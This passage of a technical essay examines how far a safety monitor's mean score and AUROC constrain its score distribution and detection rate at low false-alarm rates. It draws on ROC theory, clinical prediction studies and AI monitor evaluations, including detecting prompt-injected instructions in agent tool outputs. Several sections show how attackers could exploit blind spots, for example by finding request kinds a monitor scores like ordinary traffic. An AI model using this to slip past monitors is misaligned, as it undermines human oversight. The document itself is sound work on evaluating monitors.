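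risk/(1 − risk) = slope × m/(1 − m)

The ROC curve of the ten invented prompts has three straight pieces. The prompts' base rate m is 0.4, so the odds are 2/3. Each piece covers a share of the prompts equal to m times its rise plus (1 − m) times its run.

| Piece of the curve | Slope | Odds of harm | Risk | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1/6, 3/4) | 4.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 40% |
| (1/6, 3/4) to (2/3, 1) | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 40% |
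| (2/3, 1) to (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

The last two columns are the score distribution the example started from. A full concave ROC curve and a base rate therefore determine the whole distribution of calibrated risk, with no assumption about its family. They don't determine the raw scores of an uncalibrated monitor, because the curve depends only on the order of the scores. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) proves that the curve, the base rate and the pooled distribution of raw scores together determine the joint distribution of scores and labels.

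The curve has to be concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. Gneiting and Vogel show that a curve is concave exactly when the risk never falls as the score rises. If the curve isn't concave, some higher-scoring items are less likely to be harmful than some lower-scoring ones, so replacing each score with its risk changes the order of the items and therefore the curve.

A binormal curve is concave only if b = 1. When the spreads differ, the class with the wider spread has the higher density at both ends of the scale. With b = 0.5, items with the very lowest scores are slightly more likely to be harmful than those scoring just above them, which hardly matters because nobody puts a threshold there. With b = 2, the problem is at the highest scores, and for the monitor in the earlier table, the probability that an item is harmful peaks at the score where the FPR is 0.7%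 and falls above it. On traffic with 1% harmful items, cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.1% would lower precision from 14% to 6%.

Radiology researchers regard a visible "hook", where a binormal ROC curve dips below the chance line, as an artefact of the model. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters for simulating multireader multicase confidence-of-disease rating* restricts b to between 0.01 and 4, because outside that range curves with an AUROC of up to 0.95 have noticeable hooks. It also cites Pan and Metz's observation that binormal fits to reliable data show no hooks. Even with this restriction, an AUROC of 0.95 is compatible with any TPR from 0.006 to 0.95 at a 1% FPR.

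Calibration narrows the possible ROC curves much further. If a monitor is calibrated, the risk at each score equals the score, so its ROC curve must be concave. A calibrated monitor that is also exactly binormal must therefore have b = 1. Under both assumptions, the AUROC determines the entire ROC curve. If a large test gave an AUROC of 0.95 and a TPR of 0.75 at 1% FPR, that would show that at least one of the two assumptions is wrong.

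Calibration does not determine the shape of the tails, though. The logistic pair's curve is also concave, but its slope never exceeds 66. At a base rate of 1%, the odds of harm can't exceed 66/99, so no item could have a calibrated score above 0.40. Under the equal-spread binormal with the same mean and AUROC, 26% of harmful items would score above 0.40.

### Equal-spread binormal scores as a two-part mixture

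The equal-spread binormal model is simple enough to give the calibrated score distribution in closed form. Shift and rescale the transformed scores z so that the benign ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The harmful ones then have mean a and standard deviation 1, and the ratio of the two densities at z is e^(az − a²/2). The log-odds of harm are

log-odds of risk = log(m/(1 − m)) + a·z − a²/2

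*Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) uses the same relation to set thresholds. The relation is linear in z, so the log-odds are normally distributed within each class, with standard deviation a in both. Their mean is a²/2 below the log-odds of the base rate for benign items and a²/2 above it for harmful items. The distribution over all items is a mixture of these two normals, with weight 1 − m on the benign one and m on the harmful one.

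A mixture of two different normal curves is never normal, so these scores do not follow a logit-normal distribution. On a test set where half the cases are harmful and the AUROC is 0.95, the curves are centred at log-odds of −2.7 and 2.7, which correspond to scores of 0.06 and 0.94. With equal weights, the mixture has two peaks on the log-odds scale whenever a is above 2, which means an AUROC above 0.92. At a base rate of 1%, the harmful part is too small to form a peak and instead lengthens the right tail. A logit-normal is symmetric on the log-odds scale, so it can't match this tail.

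The mixture is another two-parameter family that a reader could recover from a report, and the calculation is easier than for the logit-normal. The mean score gives m directly, and a is √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC). For the mean of 0.10 and AUROC of 0.763 that belong to Beta(1, 9), a is 1.01. The two families then give different answers:

| Calibrated scores, mean 0.10, AUROC 0.763 | Beta(1, 9) | Equal-spread binormal |
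|---|---|---|
| Items scoring above 0.3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| TPR at a threshold of 0.3 | 15% | 20% |
| FPR at a threshold of 0.3 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Items scoring above 0.5 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 120 |

The two columns differ moderately at 0.3 and about fourfold at 0.5. The mean and AUROC provide no basis for choosing between them.

### How well the binormal form fits

The main defence of the binormal model is empirical. *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986) collected ROC curves from psychology experiments and several practical fields of diagnosis, and found that a straight line fitted them well on binormal axes. *The Robustness of the "Binormal" Assumptions Used in Fitting ROC Curves* (Hanley, 1988) lists further justifications, from probability theory to convenience, and adds one of its own: even when another form is correct, the binormal fit differs too little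 from it to matter in practice. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics with applications* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) still calls the model a typical assumption in work on diagnostic tests, but notes that other distributions may suit some fields better.

This evidence supports the straight line much better than it supports b = 1, because b is the line's slope and the lines Swets fitted had varying slopes. *The effects of criterion variability on relative operating characteristics* (Brown and Emmerich, 1995) reports that in hearing experiments, where theory predicted normal distributions of equal variance, slopes are often below 1 and the lines are not strictly straight.

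Gneiting and Vogel fitted the model to four data sets and got values of b between 0.65 and 1.22. They tested each fit by simulating data from the fitted curve and checking whether the real data lay unusually far from it. At the usual 5% level, the two medical data sets with fewer than 120 people passed, but the two with thousands of observations failed. One of the two that failed contains 3,450 scores from a machine-learning classifier that predicts which receptor HIV uses to enter cells. Its fitted values, a = 1.58 and b = 0.65, give an AUROC of 0.907 and a TPR of 0.53 at 1% FPR. With the same AUROC but equal spreads, the TPR would be 0.33.

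A good overall fit is weak evidence that a curve is accurate at very low FPR. Gneiting and Vogel measure the distance between curves over the whole FPR axis, and their binormal fits with b left free have distances between 0.008 and 0.043. A fitted curve that was off by 0.16 in TPR at every FPR below 1%, and perfect elsewhere, would have a distance of only 0.016. The logistic pair and the equal-spread binormal differ by that same 0.16 in TPR at 0.1% FPR. Small samples make the problem worse. With 100 benign items, the lowest observable FPR above zero is 1%, so any figure for 0.1% comes from the fitted model.

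Hanley's defence also concerned rating data, in which a person sorts cases into a few categories, which gives only a few points on the curve. In his 1996 review, he reports that two investigators could find no case where the binormal model would seriously mislead for such data. He asks separately whether to use the model for results on a continuous scale, which many monitors use. Walsh (1997), in *Limitations to the Robustness of Binormal ROC Curves*, examined how much a wrong model and the placement of the decision thresholds affect the conclusions.

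Another parametric method had errors concentrated at low false-positive rates. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in the Presence of an Imperfect Reference* (2026) simulated 1,000 data sets and compared methods that model the ratio of the two densities on a scale fixed in advance. When neither fixed scale suited the data, one method underestimated the curve at low false-positive rates and the other underestimated it at high ones.

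The binormal curve also cannot represent attacks that outscore every benign item. A monitor could catch such attacks with no false alarms, so its ROC curve would start with a vertical edge. On the binormal curve, the TPR always falls to zero as the FPR does. Gneiting and Vogel found straight edges in all three of their biomedical ROC curves. For one, based on a blood marker measured in 113 patients, they fitted a curve whose vertical edge covers 24% of the positive cases, though some of that edge may be chance in such a small sample.

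Some monitor developers avoid the extrapolation by measuring performance at low FPRs directly. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tests probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, and plots FPR on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10% before taking the area under the curve. On that scale, FPRs from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 1% to 10%, whereas they take up less than a hundredth of the FPR axis on an ordinary ROC curve.

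## What stays undetermined without an assumed distribution

A mean and an AUROC determine a complete score distribution if we assume it is beta, logit-normal or equal-spread binormal, but each assumption gives a different distribution. If a calibrated monitor rounds its scores to two decimal places, there are 101 possible scores, and describing their distribution takes 100 independent numbers. Without an assumed family, the mean and AUROC give only two equations for those 100 numbers. Very different monitors can therefore have the same mean and AUROC, even if all of them are perfectly calibrated.

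### Three calibrated monitors

Three hypothetical monitors are perfectly calibrated, and each is tested on data in which half the items are harmful, so each has a mean score of 0.5. The *even* monitor spreads its scores uniformly from 0 to 1. The *two-level* monitor gives a score of 1/6 to half the items and 5/6 to the other half. The *three-level* monitor gives 21.1% of items a score of 0, 57.7% a score of 0.5 and 21.1% a score of 1.

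All three have an AUROC of 5/6. When the mean is 0.5, the AUROC equals 1/2 plus the average gap between two random scores, by the Gini identity, and that gap is 1/3 in each case. For the two-level monitor, the gap averages 1/3 because half of random pairs are 2/3 apart and the other half are tied.

| Monitor | Flagged at 0.9 | TPR | FPR | Flagged at 0.6 | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
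| Even | 10% | 0.19 | 0.01 | 40% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Two-level | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Three-level | 21% | 0.42 | 0 | 21% | 0.42 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the three-level monitor catches 42% of the harmful items with no false alarms, while the two-level monitor never raises an alert. A reader given only the mean and AUROC could not tell which result to expect.

The example is consistent with the theorem of Sadatsafavi and colleagues, because no family that meets their conditions contains all three distributions. The cumulative curves of the even and two-level monitors cross three times, and the theorem allows only one crossing. The example also works without ties. If the two-level monitor instead spread its scores evenly over two narrow bands, from 0.157 to 0.187 and from 0.813 to 0.843, its mean and AUROC would be the same and it would still flag nothing at 0.9.

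Which of the three monitors is best depends on the threshold. The three-level monitor does best at 0.9, but at 0.6 the two-level monitor catches twice as many harmful items, though it also raises some false alarms. Such reversals are unavoidable when two calibrated monitors have the same base rate and AUROC but different score distributions, because the areas under their Lorenz curves are equal and the curves must therefore cross. For continuous scores, Delong and Wüthrich prove that the monitors' curves of expected loss against threshold cross as many times as their Lorenz curves do.

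When two ROC curves cross, the classifier with the lower AUROC can be the better choice. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, used data from eight hospitals to simulate a sepsis warning system where capacity to respond was limited. Up to 22.8% more patients who needed care received it with a model whose AUROC was 0.806 than with one whose AUROC was 0.826.

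### The same report at a base rate of 1%

The differences are larger when harm is rare. Take two calibrated monitors on traffic with 1% harmful items, each with a mean score of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.95. The *broad* monitor gives 10.9% of items a risk of 9.2% and the rest a risk of 0. The *sharp* monitor gives 0.9% of items a risk of 100% and the rest a risk of about 0.1%. The table shows the results on 100,000 items, 1,000 of them harmful, if each monitor flags its higher-scoring group.

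| | Broad monitor | Sharp monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Items flagged | 10,900 | 900 |
| Harmful items caught | 1,000 | 900 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 0 |
| TPR | 1 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0 |
| Precision | 9.2% | 100% |

Counting pairs, with each tie counted as half, shows that both monitors have an AUROC of 0.95. The broad monitor scores every harmful item above 90% of the benign items and ties it with the other 10%, which gives 0.90 + 0.05. The sharp monitor scores 90% of the harmful items above every benign item and ties the other 10% with all of them, which also gives 0.90 + 0.05.

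The broad monitor would suit a low-compute first stage that passes suspicious items to a more careful check, but it would be useless for automatic blocking because ten in eleven of its alerts are false. The sharp monitor could block automatically, but an attacker who found the kind of request it misses would almost never be blocked, since those requests get the same score as ordinary traffic. A reader who assumed a beta distribution would recover the same steadily falling curve from both reports, which would not match either monitor's actual scores.

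### How far the AUROC limits the TPR

The AUROC puts some limits on the TPR at a given FPR. Let c be the AUROC, and suppose the ROC curve passes through the point with FPR α and TPR t. If the monitor is calibrated, the curve is concave, so it never falls below the line segment joining any two of its points.

This gives an upper limit. The curve has to stay on or above the line from (0, 0) to (α, t) and the line from there to (1, 1). The area below those two lines is (1 + t − α)/2, and it can't exceed c. Therefore

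TPR ≤ 2c − 1 + α

For the lower limit, consider a straight line that touches the curve at (α, t). A concave curve lies on or below such a line, so the line cuts a triangle off the top left corner of the plot that the curve can't enter. The area of this triangle can't exceed 1 − c, the total area above the curve. If t is below one half, the smallest possible triangle comes from the line through (0, 0), which reaches the top of the plot at an FPR of α/t. The triangle's area is then α/(2t), so

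TPR ≥ α / (2(1 − c)), if α ≤ 1 − c

If t is one half or more, the smallest triangle is the one whose sloping side has (α, t) as its midpoint. Its area is 2α(1 − t), which gives

TPR ≥ 1 − (1 − c)/(2α), if α is between 1 − c and 1/2

With an AUROC of 0.95 and an FPR of 1%, the limits on the true positive rate are 0.10 and 0.91. Calibrated monitors can reach both. The broad monitor reaches the lower limit if its operator keeps the FPR to 1% by reviewing a random tenth of the tied items. A monitor reaches the upper limit if it assigns a risk of 48% to 1.9% of items and a risk of about 0.09% to the rest.

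Most published work on such limits does the reverse, bounding the area from a single operating point. van den Hout (2003), in *The Area under an ROC Curve with Limited Information*, derived limits for any curve that never falls and tighter ones for concave curves. Stein, in *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, applied single-point limits to Covid-19 diagnosis and credit card fraud. Zhang and Mueller (2005), in *A Note on ROC Analysis and Non-Parametric Estimate of Sensitivity*, corrected an earlier formula that psychologists used to estimate the area under a concave curve from one point. In the code reproduced in the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/sigdetinR*, their estimate is exactly halfway between the smallest and largest areas used above.

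An uncalibrated monitor need not have a concave curve, and the limits are then wider. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, uses only the fact that an ROC curve never falls. To the right of α the curve stays at t or higher, so the area is at least t(1 − α). To the left it stays at t or lower, so the area is at most 1 − α(1 − t). Sameni's example is a classifier with a TPR of 0.80 at an FPR of 0.25, whose AUROC could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.95. If its curve were concave, the range would shrink to between 0.775 and 0.90. Solving Sameni's inequalities for t gives

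1 − (1 − c)/α ≤ TPR ≤ c/(1 − α)

where a lower limit below 0 counts as 0 and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. Gneiting and Vogel show that every curve that runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) without falling is the ROC curve of some pair of score distributions, so there is no further restriction to exploit.

| FPR | TPR if calibrated, AUROC 0.95 | TPR for any monitor, AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 to 0.90 | 0 to 0.95 |
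| 1% | 0.10 to 0.91 | 0 to 0.96 |
| 5% | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.75 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 |

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 can have a TPR of zero at a 1% FPR. This happens if 5% of benign items, perhaps messages from professional security testers, score higher than every attack, and every attack scores higher than the other 95%. To guarantee that a monitor catches at least half of all attacks at a 1% FPR, its AUROC has to be at least 0.99 if the monitor is calibrated and 0.995 if it isn't.

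The mean score does not narrow the range of possible true positive rates at a 1% FPR, which runs from 0.10 to 0.91 whether the mean is 0.01 or 0.5. For a calibrated monitor, the mean equals the base rate, and any concave ROC curve is possible at any base rate, because the curve's slope and the base rate together give each item a calibrated risk. The mean does affect precision. At a 1% FPR, the two ends of the range correspond to precisions of 9% and 48% if the base rate is 1%, and 53% and 91% if it is 10%.

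Tests of real monitors also show that AUROC is a poor guide to detection at low false-alarm rates. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that combine a language model's internal activity with information visible from outside the model. One predicts whether an input is high-stakes and has an AUROC of 0.957. Another predicts whether the model will refuse a request and has an AUROC of 0.935. With thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 5%, the high-stakes monitor detected 64% of its targets and the refusal monitor detected 72%. The tasks differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but ranking the monitors by AUROC would give the opposite order.

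Gao's most extreme case is a monitor that predicts whether an AI agent will carry out instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate it detected none of 38 positive cases. This suggests an ROC curve with a flat start but doesn't prove it, because the AUROC compared single attempts while the detection rate counted groups of ten, and the threshold came from separate calibration data. Gao had also set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and treats the result as insufficiently supported.

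Also reporting a measured operating point would narrow the range if the test is large enough. Gao calculates that certifying any threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent benign cases. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% rate. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* prefers an area over a range of low FPRs, partly because the TPR at one FPR is often too sensitive to noise.

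### Scores that are not calibrated

Without calibration, the AUROC does not restrict the pooled score distribution, because any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. If a monitor's scores have a continuous distribution with cumulative curve F, two steps can give them any other continuous distribution, with cumulative curve G. Replacing each score s with F(s), the share of items that score s or lower, makes the scores uniform from 0 to 1. Replacing each of these new scores with the matching quantile of G then makes them follow G. Every item keeps its rank, so the AUROC stays the same.

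A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 can have uniform scores, scores bunched between 0.4 and 0.5, or scores with three peaks and a heavy tail. Knowing the mean as well rules out only the distributions with a different mean. If the mean is 0.10, at most 20% of items can score 0.5 or more, since a larger share would push the mean above 0.10. Knowing the AUROC doesn't lower that limit.

Gneiting and Vogel describe a transformation that shows how much the mean score can differ from the base rate. It makes the benign scores uniform from 0 to 1, so that a harmful item's score is the share of benign items it outscores. The mean score of the harmful items then equals the AUROC. With an AUROC of 0.95 and a base rate of 1%, the overall mean is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.50, which is fifty times the base rate.

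Temperature scaling, described earlier, is one order-preserving transformation, and Platt scaling, which passes every score through a fitted S-shaped curve, is another. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction*, applied Platt scaling to ten versions of a model that predicts sepsis from hospital records. For every version, the average gap between scores and observed rates fell from above 0.37 to below 0.002. After scaling, no score was above 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 would have produced no alerts. (The small gap is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because the scores occupied only two or three of the ten bins used to measure it.)

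The TPR limits for arbitrary monitors in the table above still hold for uncalibrated scores, but each applies at a given FPR. A reader who knows the threshold only as a score, such as 0.8, cannot find the corresponding FPR.

### Several kinds of harm in one figure

A pooled AUROC is also an average over different kinds of harm. If a test compares all harmful items with the same set of benign items, the pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of the harmful items. Suppose 90% of the harmful items are blatant requests for weapons instructions, which the monitor separates perfectly from benign traffic, and 10% are disguised cyberattacks, which it scores no differently from benign traffic. The pooled AUROC is

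0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

At a 1% FPR, this monitor catches all of the weapons requests and 1% of the cyberattacks, for an overall TPR of 0.901. It has the same ROC curve as the sharp monitor. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 on both kinds of request would have the same pooled AUROC but would be far better for someone worried about cyberattacks.

Because of this weighting, a pooled AUROC of c can hide an AUROC as low as 1 − (1 − c)/w on a kind of harm that makes up a share w of the harmful items. With a pooled AUROC of 0.95, a kind that makes up 20% of the harmful items must have an AUROC of at least 0.75, and one that makes up 10% must have at least 0.5. A kind that makes up 5% or less could have an AUROC of 0, which means the monitor scores every such item below all benign traffic.

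These weights come from the test set, and attackers can change them. If disguised cyberattacks grew from a tenth to half of all attacks, the pooled AUROC in the example would fall to 0.75 without any change in the monitor. ShieldGemma, a real moderation model, has a gap of this kind. Hu reports that it misses most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, a benchmark that covers a wider range of harms than the four types in ShieldGemma's policy.

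Benign items also come in kinds. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove the general formula

AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · AUROCᵢⱼ

Here AUROCᵢⱼ compares the harmful items of group i with the benign items of group j, and wᵢⱼ is group i's share of all harmful items times group j's share of all benign items. In their toy example, two groups of three items each have a pooled AUROC of 0.89, but the AUROC within one group is only 0.5.

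The pooled AUROC can also understate how well a monitor performs within each setting. Suppose benign casual chat scores 0.02 and harmful chat 0.3, while benign security questions score 0.4 and harmful ones 0.9. The monitor separates the classes perfectly within each setting, so a separate threshold for each would remove every error. But harmful chat scores lower than benign security questions, so the pooled AUROC is only 0.75 if both settings contribute equally to each class.

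A pooled AUROC can depend mostly on comparisons between groups. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines predictors of whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will fail. A predictor that used only each task's difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC was exactly 0.5 because it gave them all the same score. Pairs from the same task were a tiny fraction of all pairs, so they hardly affected the pooled AUROC.

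The same thing could happen to a safety monitor if the harmful and benign test items come from different sources. A monitor that recognised only the source would do well on the test and fail elsewhere. Abbasi and colleagues found that surface features, such as fixed attack strings, separated the classes within each of their two benchmarks of AI agents' tool use. One type of detector reached an AUROC of 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo, one of the two benchmarks. None of the detectors trained on the other benchmark ranked AgentDojo's traces better than chance.

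Publishing an AUROC for each kind of harm removes much of this ambiguity. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), for example, splits its results by four types of attack on AI agents to check whether the overall result comes mainly from the most common type. But splitting the results makes each AUROC less precise, because it is based on fewer trajectories. The 95% confidence intervals for one model's AUROCs are already about 0.11 wide with all 108 trajectories, and the rarest attack type has only 21.

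### Which items, and how many alarms per task

Two monitors can have the same ROC curve and the same score distribution and still flag different items. Swapping the scores of two benign items, or of two harmful ones, changes neither the curve nor the distribution, but it can change which of the two gets flagged. Siddappa and colleagues compared the patients flagged by their sepsis models, which differed only in how they handled missing data. Among eight of the methods, 22 of the 28 pairs had AUROCs that did not differ significantly. When each model flagged its top 10% of patients, those flagged by both models in a pair made up only 52% to 75% of those flagged by at least one. Two monitors with matching reports could likewise miss different attacks, and running both might catch more than either alone.

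If the monitor scores an agent's work in steps, the way false alarms are spread across tasks is also unknown. Suppose each task has ten steps, the FPR is 5% per step, and an alarm at any step interrupts the whole task. If false alarms at different steps are independent, 40% of harmless tasks will be interrupted, as Gao calculates. The share falls to 5% if false alarms always occur at all ten steps of a task together, and rises to 50% if no task has more than one. The step-level AUROC and mean score are the same in all three cases.

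## Simulations and clinical data on reconstructed distributions

Medical statisticians reconstruct risk distributions to choose sample sizes for external validation, which tests a risk model on new patients. If the predicted risks are close together, it takes many patients to tell whether those with higher predicted risks have worse outcomes.

Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by simulation in *External validation of clinical prediction models*. They estimated the calibration slope, which is 1 for a calibrated model and below 1 if its predictions are too extreme. When the log-odds of the predicted risks had a standard deviation of only 0.2, even a study with about 500 patients who had the outcome gave a 95% confidence interval for the slope more than 1 wide, which is too wide to distinguish a calibrated model from a badly overconfident one.

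Value-of-information analysis also needs the distribution. It estimates how much decisions would improve if a further study removed the uncertainty about a model's performance. The usual measure of performance is net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives at a chosen risk threshold, so the analyst must know how many patients fall on each side of that threshold.

### The mcmapper simulation

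Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested their algorithms on every mean from 0.01 to 0.50 and every AUROC from 0.51 to 0.99, in steps of 0.01. That makes 2,450 pairs for each of the beta, logit-normal and probit-normal families. They didn't need to test means above 0.5, because the solutions there are mirror images of those below 0.5.

For each pair, the software found the two parameters of the distribution. The researchers then drew a large number of risks from it, assigned each simulated patient the outcome with probability equal to their risk, and calculated the mean and AUROC of the simulated data. For typical values, the results were within 0.005 of the originals. Much of that error is probably simulation noise. With these sample sizes, the standard error was about 0.001, and over several thousand comparisons the largest error from chance alone would be nearly 0.004.

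This simulation tests whether the parameters found by numerical inversion produce the requested mean and AUROC. It does not test whether real risks follow any of the three families, because every simulated risk came from the family the software assumed. The simulated risks were also calibrated by construction. Sadatsafavi and colleagues leave the choice of family to the user and suggest checking it against a published histogram or ROC curve where one exists.

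### How much the standard deviation depends on the family

Under Stern's linear approximation, c ≈ 1/2 + 0.28 × SD/(m(1 − m)), the choice of distribution family seems unimportant. The exact coefficient is 0.289 for a uniform distribution, 0.287 for a half-sine and 0.286 for a symmetric triangle. For beta distributions with the same range of standard deviations as the uniform, it ranges from 0.271 at a mean of 0.01 to 0.289 at a mean of 0.5.

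At high AUROCs the beta must fall below the line, because a perfect model has an AUROC of 1 and a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). At a mean of 0.01, the line would give that model an AUROC of 3.3. No calibrated distribution can lie above the uniform distribution's line, because the uniform has the largest average gap between two scores for a given standard deviation.

The line therefore estimates the standard deviation poorly when the outcome is rare and the AUROC is high. With a mean of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.95, it gives a standard deviation of 0.016, while the beta distribution with those values has a standard deviation of 0.032. The broad and sharp calibrated monitors described earlier, which have the same mean and AUROC, have standard deviations of 0.029 and 0.094.

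The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Stern shows that for any calibrated model it equals m(1 − m) − SD², where m is the mean score, so a reader who has the mean and the Brier score can calculate the standard deviation without assuming a family of distributions. The shape of the distribution would still be unknown. Stern expects the beta distribution to be a reasonable approximation for many or most real populations, but offers no data on this.

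### A reconstruction compared with a histogram

The developers of the COVID-19 deterioration model used as an example in *mcmapper* published a histogram of its predicted risks for the 8,239 patients in the London validation sample, which allows a rare check of a reconstruction against real predictions. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, matched the histogram by trial and error with Beta(1.33, 1.75). The table compares that distribution with the beta distribution recovered from the reported mean of 0.43 and AUROC of 0.77.

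| | Matched to the histogram | Recovered from mean and AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Beta(1.33, 1.75) | Beta(1.55, 2.06) |
| AUROC if calibrated | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation | 0.245 | 0.231 |
| Patients with risk above 0.75 | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Patients with risk above 0.9 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Patients needed for a new validation | 949 | about 1,030 |

The last row is the number of patients needed for a 95% confidence interval 0.3 wide for the calibration slope. Riley and colleagues calculated the first figure, and the same method applied to the recovered distribution gives the second. The reconstruction works well for planning a study, because its figure is 8% too high and the study would therefore recruit slightly more patients than it needs. It does worse in the upper tail, where it underestimates the number of patients with predicted risks above 0.9 by about a third.

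Sampling error in the AUROC is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the reported 95% confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 0.78. Slight miscalibration may explain some of it. The calibration slope in London was 0.96, which suggests that the predictions were a little too spread out, although its confidence interval includes 1. The histogram match is also approximate. This is an easy case, since the outcome was common, the AUROC was moderate and a beta distribution can fit the histogram's shape.

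Riley and colleagues nevertheless prefer a published histogram or a pilot study, and call inferring the distribution from the AUROC "a last resort". The version they describe assumes that the log-odds follow the equal-spread binormal model.

### Sample sizes when the assumed shape is wrong

Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, derived sample-size formulas that need little more than the AUROC and the base rate. Some formulas assume the log-odds are normal over all patients, and others assume they are normal within each outcome group. The researchers then simulated 10,000 data sets per scenario, including some in which the log-odds were strongly skewed because the model used only yes-or-no predictors.

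With normal log-odds, the formula for the standard error of the AUROC was within 4% of the true value. With skewed log-odds, it gave standard errors up to 8% too small for AUROCs up to 0.8, and up to 17% too small at 0.9. The required sample size is proportional to the square of the standard error, so a standard error that is 17% too small makes the calculated sample size about 31% too small. The calibration formulas sometimes had larger errors, with one giving standard errors up to 27% too small when the AUROC was above 0.8.

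Pavlou and colleagues argue that such skew is unusual, because most medical models add up many weakly related predictors, and the total tends to be roughly normal. That argument does not apply to a neural network trained to separate harmful prompts from benign ones. Safety monitors also often have AUROCs above 0.9, where the errors were largest.

A later test of Pavlou's sample size formula was more encouraging. In *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025) fitted several kinds of model separately to the records of 217,216 patients with acute coronary syndrome and 54,081 with heart failure. They treated the fitted risks as the truth and simulated outcomes from them. In the heart failure data, two of the tree-based methods produced log-odds that were skewed and had two peaks. The formula's sample sizes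 still met the target precision for the AUROC in every scenario, including those with AUROCs of about 0.96.

However, an assumed shape can give an accurate standard error for the AUROC and still give the wrong number of patients above a high threshold, because the standard error averages over all pairs of patients. The same study also produced predictions that none of the three families can represent. In the coronary data, two of the tree-based methods gave most patients a predicted risk of exactly 0, because none of the trees in the model predicted death for them. The cumulative curve of these predictions jumps at 0, so the theorem does not apply.

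Snell and colleagues give an example where the logit-normal seems to fit. The developers of a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis reported that its log-odds were approximately normal, with mean −1.75 and standard deviation 1.47. In another population, the mean was −2.67 and the standard deviation 1.56. A validation study would need 2,430 patients in the first population and 3,156 in the second to estimate the calibration slope with a confidence interval 0.2 wide, so the parameters have to come from the population in question even when the logit-normal is the right family.

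### Variation in AUROC between settings

The AUROC also changes from one population to another. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it changes, using 469 cardiovascular models that other researchers had tested on new data. The models had 1,603 external validations in total, but half the models had no more than two each, too few to estimate the variation for a single model, so van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated how the variation is distributed across all the models.

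The standard deviation of a model's true AUROC between settings averaged 0.055. This variation is separate from sampling error, so larger studies would not remove it. If the standard deviation is 0.05, a 95% prediction interval for the AUROC in a new setting extends at least 0.1 above and below the average, however many validations there have been. A model with an average AUROC of 0.7 could have 0.6 in one hospital and 0.8 in another.

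Much smaller changes can alter a reconstruction considerably. Beta(1, 9), recovered earlier from a mean of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.763, puts 4.0% of patients above a risk of 0.3. In a new setting with the same mean, the share is 1.0% if the AUROC is 0.698 and 8.1% if it is 0.835. These figures also assume that the model stays calibrated. When the AUROC falls because predictors work differently in the new setting, calibration may fail too, in which case the reconstruction no longer describes the scores.

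The 0.055 figure comes from heart disease models, most of which presumably had AUROCs well below 0.95, and nothing shows that it applies to safety monitors. One reason it may not is that an AUROC of 0.95 cannot rise by 0.1. It can still fall to 0.85, which under the equal-spread binormal model would cut the TPR at a 1% FPR from 0.50 to 0.19.

One response is to include the uncertainty in the calculation, as *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) does for the COVID-19 model. Using results from eight regions, it draws 10,000 sets of plausible values instead of assuming one base rate and one AUROC, and calculates the sample size from all of them. It still assumes that the calibrated risks are logit-normal, so the result reflects uncertainty about those values but not about the shape of the distribution.

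### Sampling error in a test with 200 items

Suppose a monitor has an AUROC of 0.95 on a test with 100 harmful and 100 benign items. A formula by Newcombe, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues used to set their simulation sizes, gives the standard error from the AUROC c and the numbers of harmful and benign items, n₁ and n₀:

SE² = c(1 − c) × [1 + k(1 − c)/(2 − c) + kc/(1 + c)] / (n₁n₀), where k = (n₁ + n₀)/2 − 1

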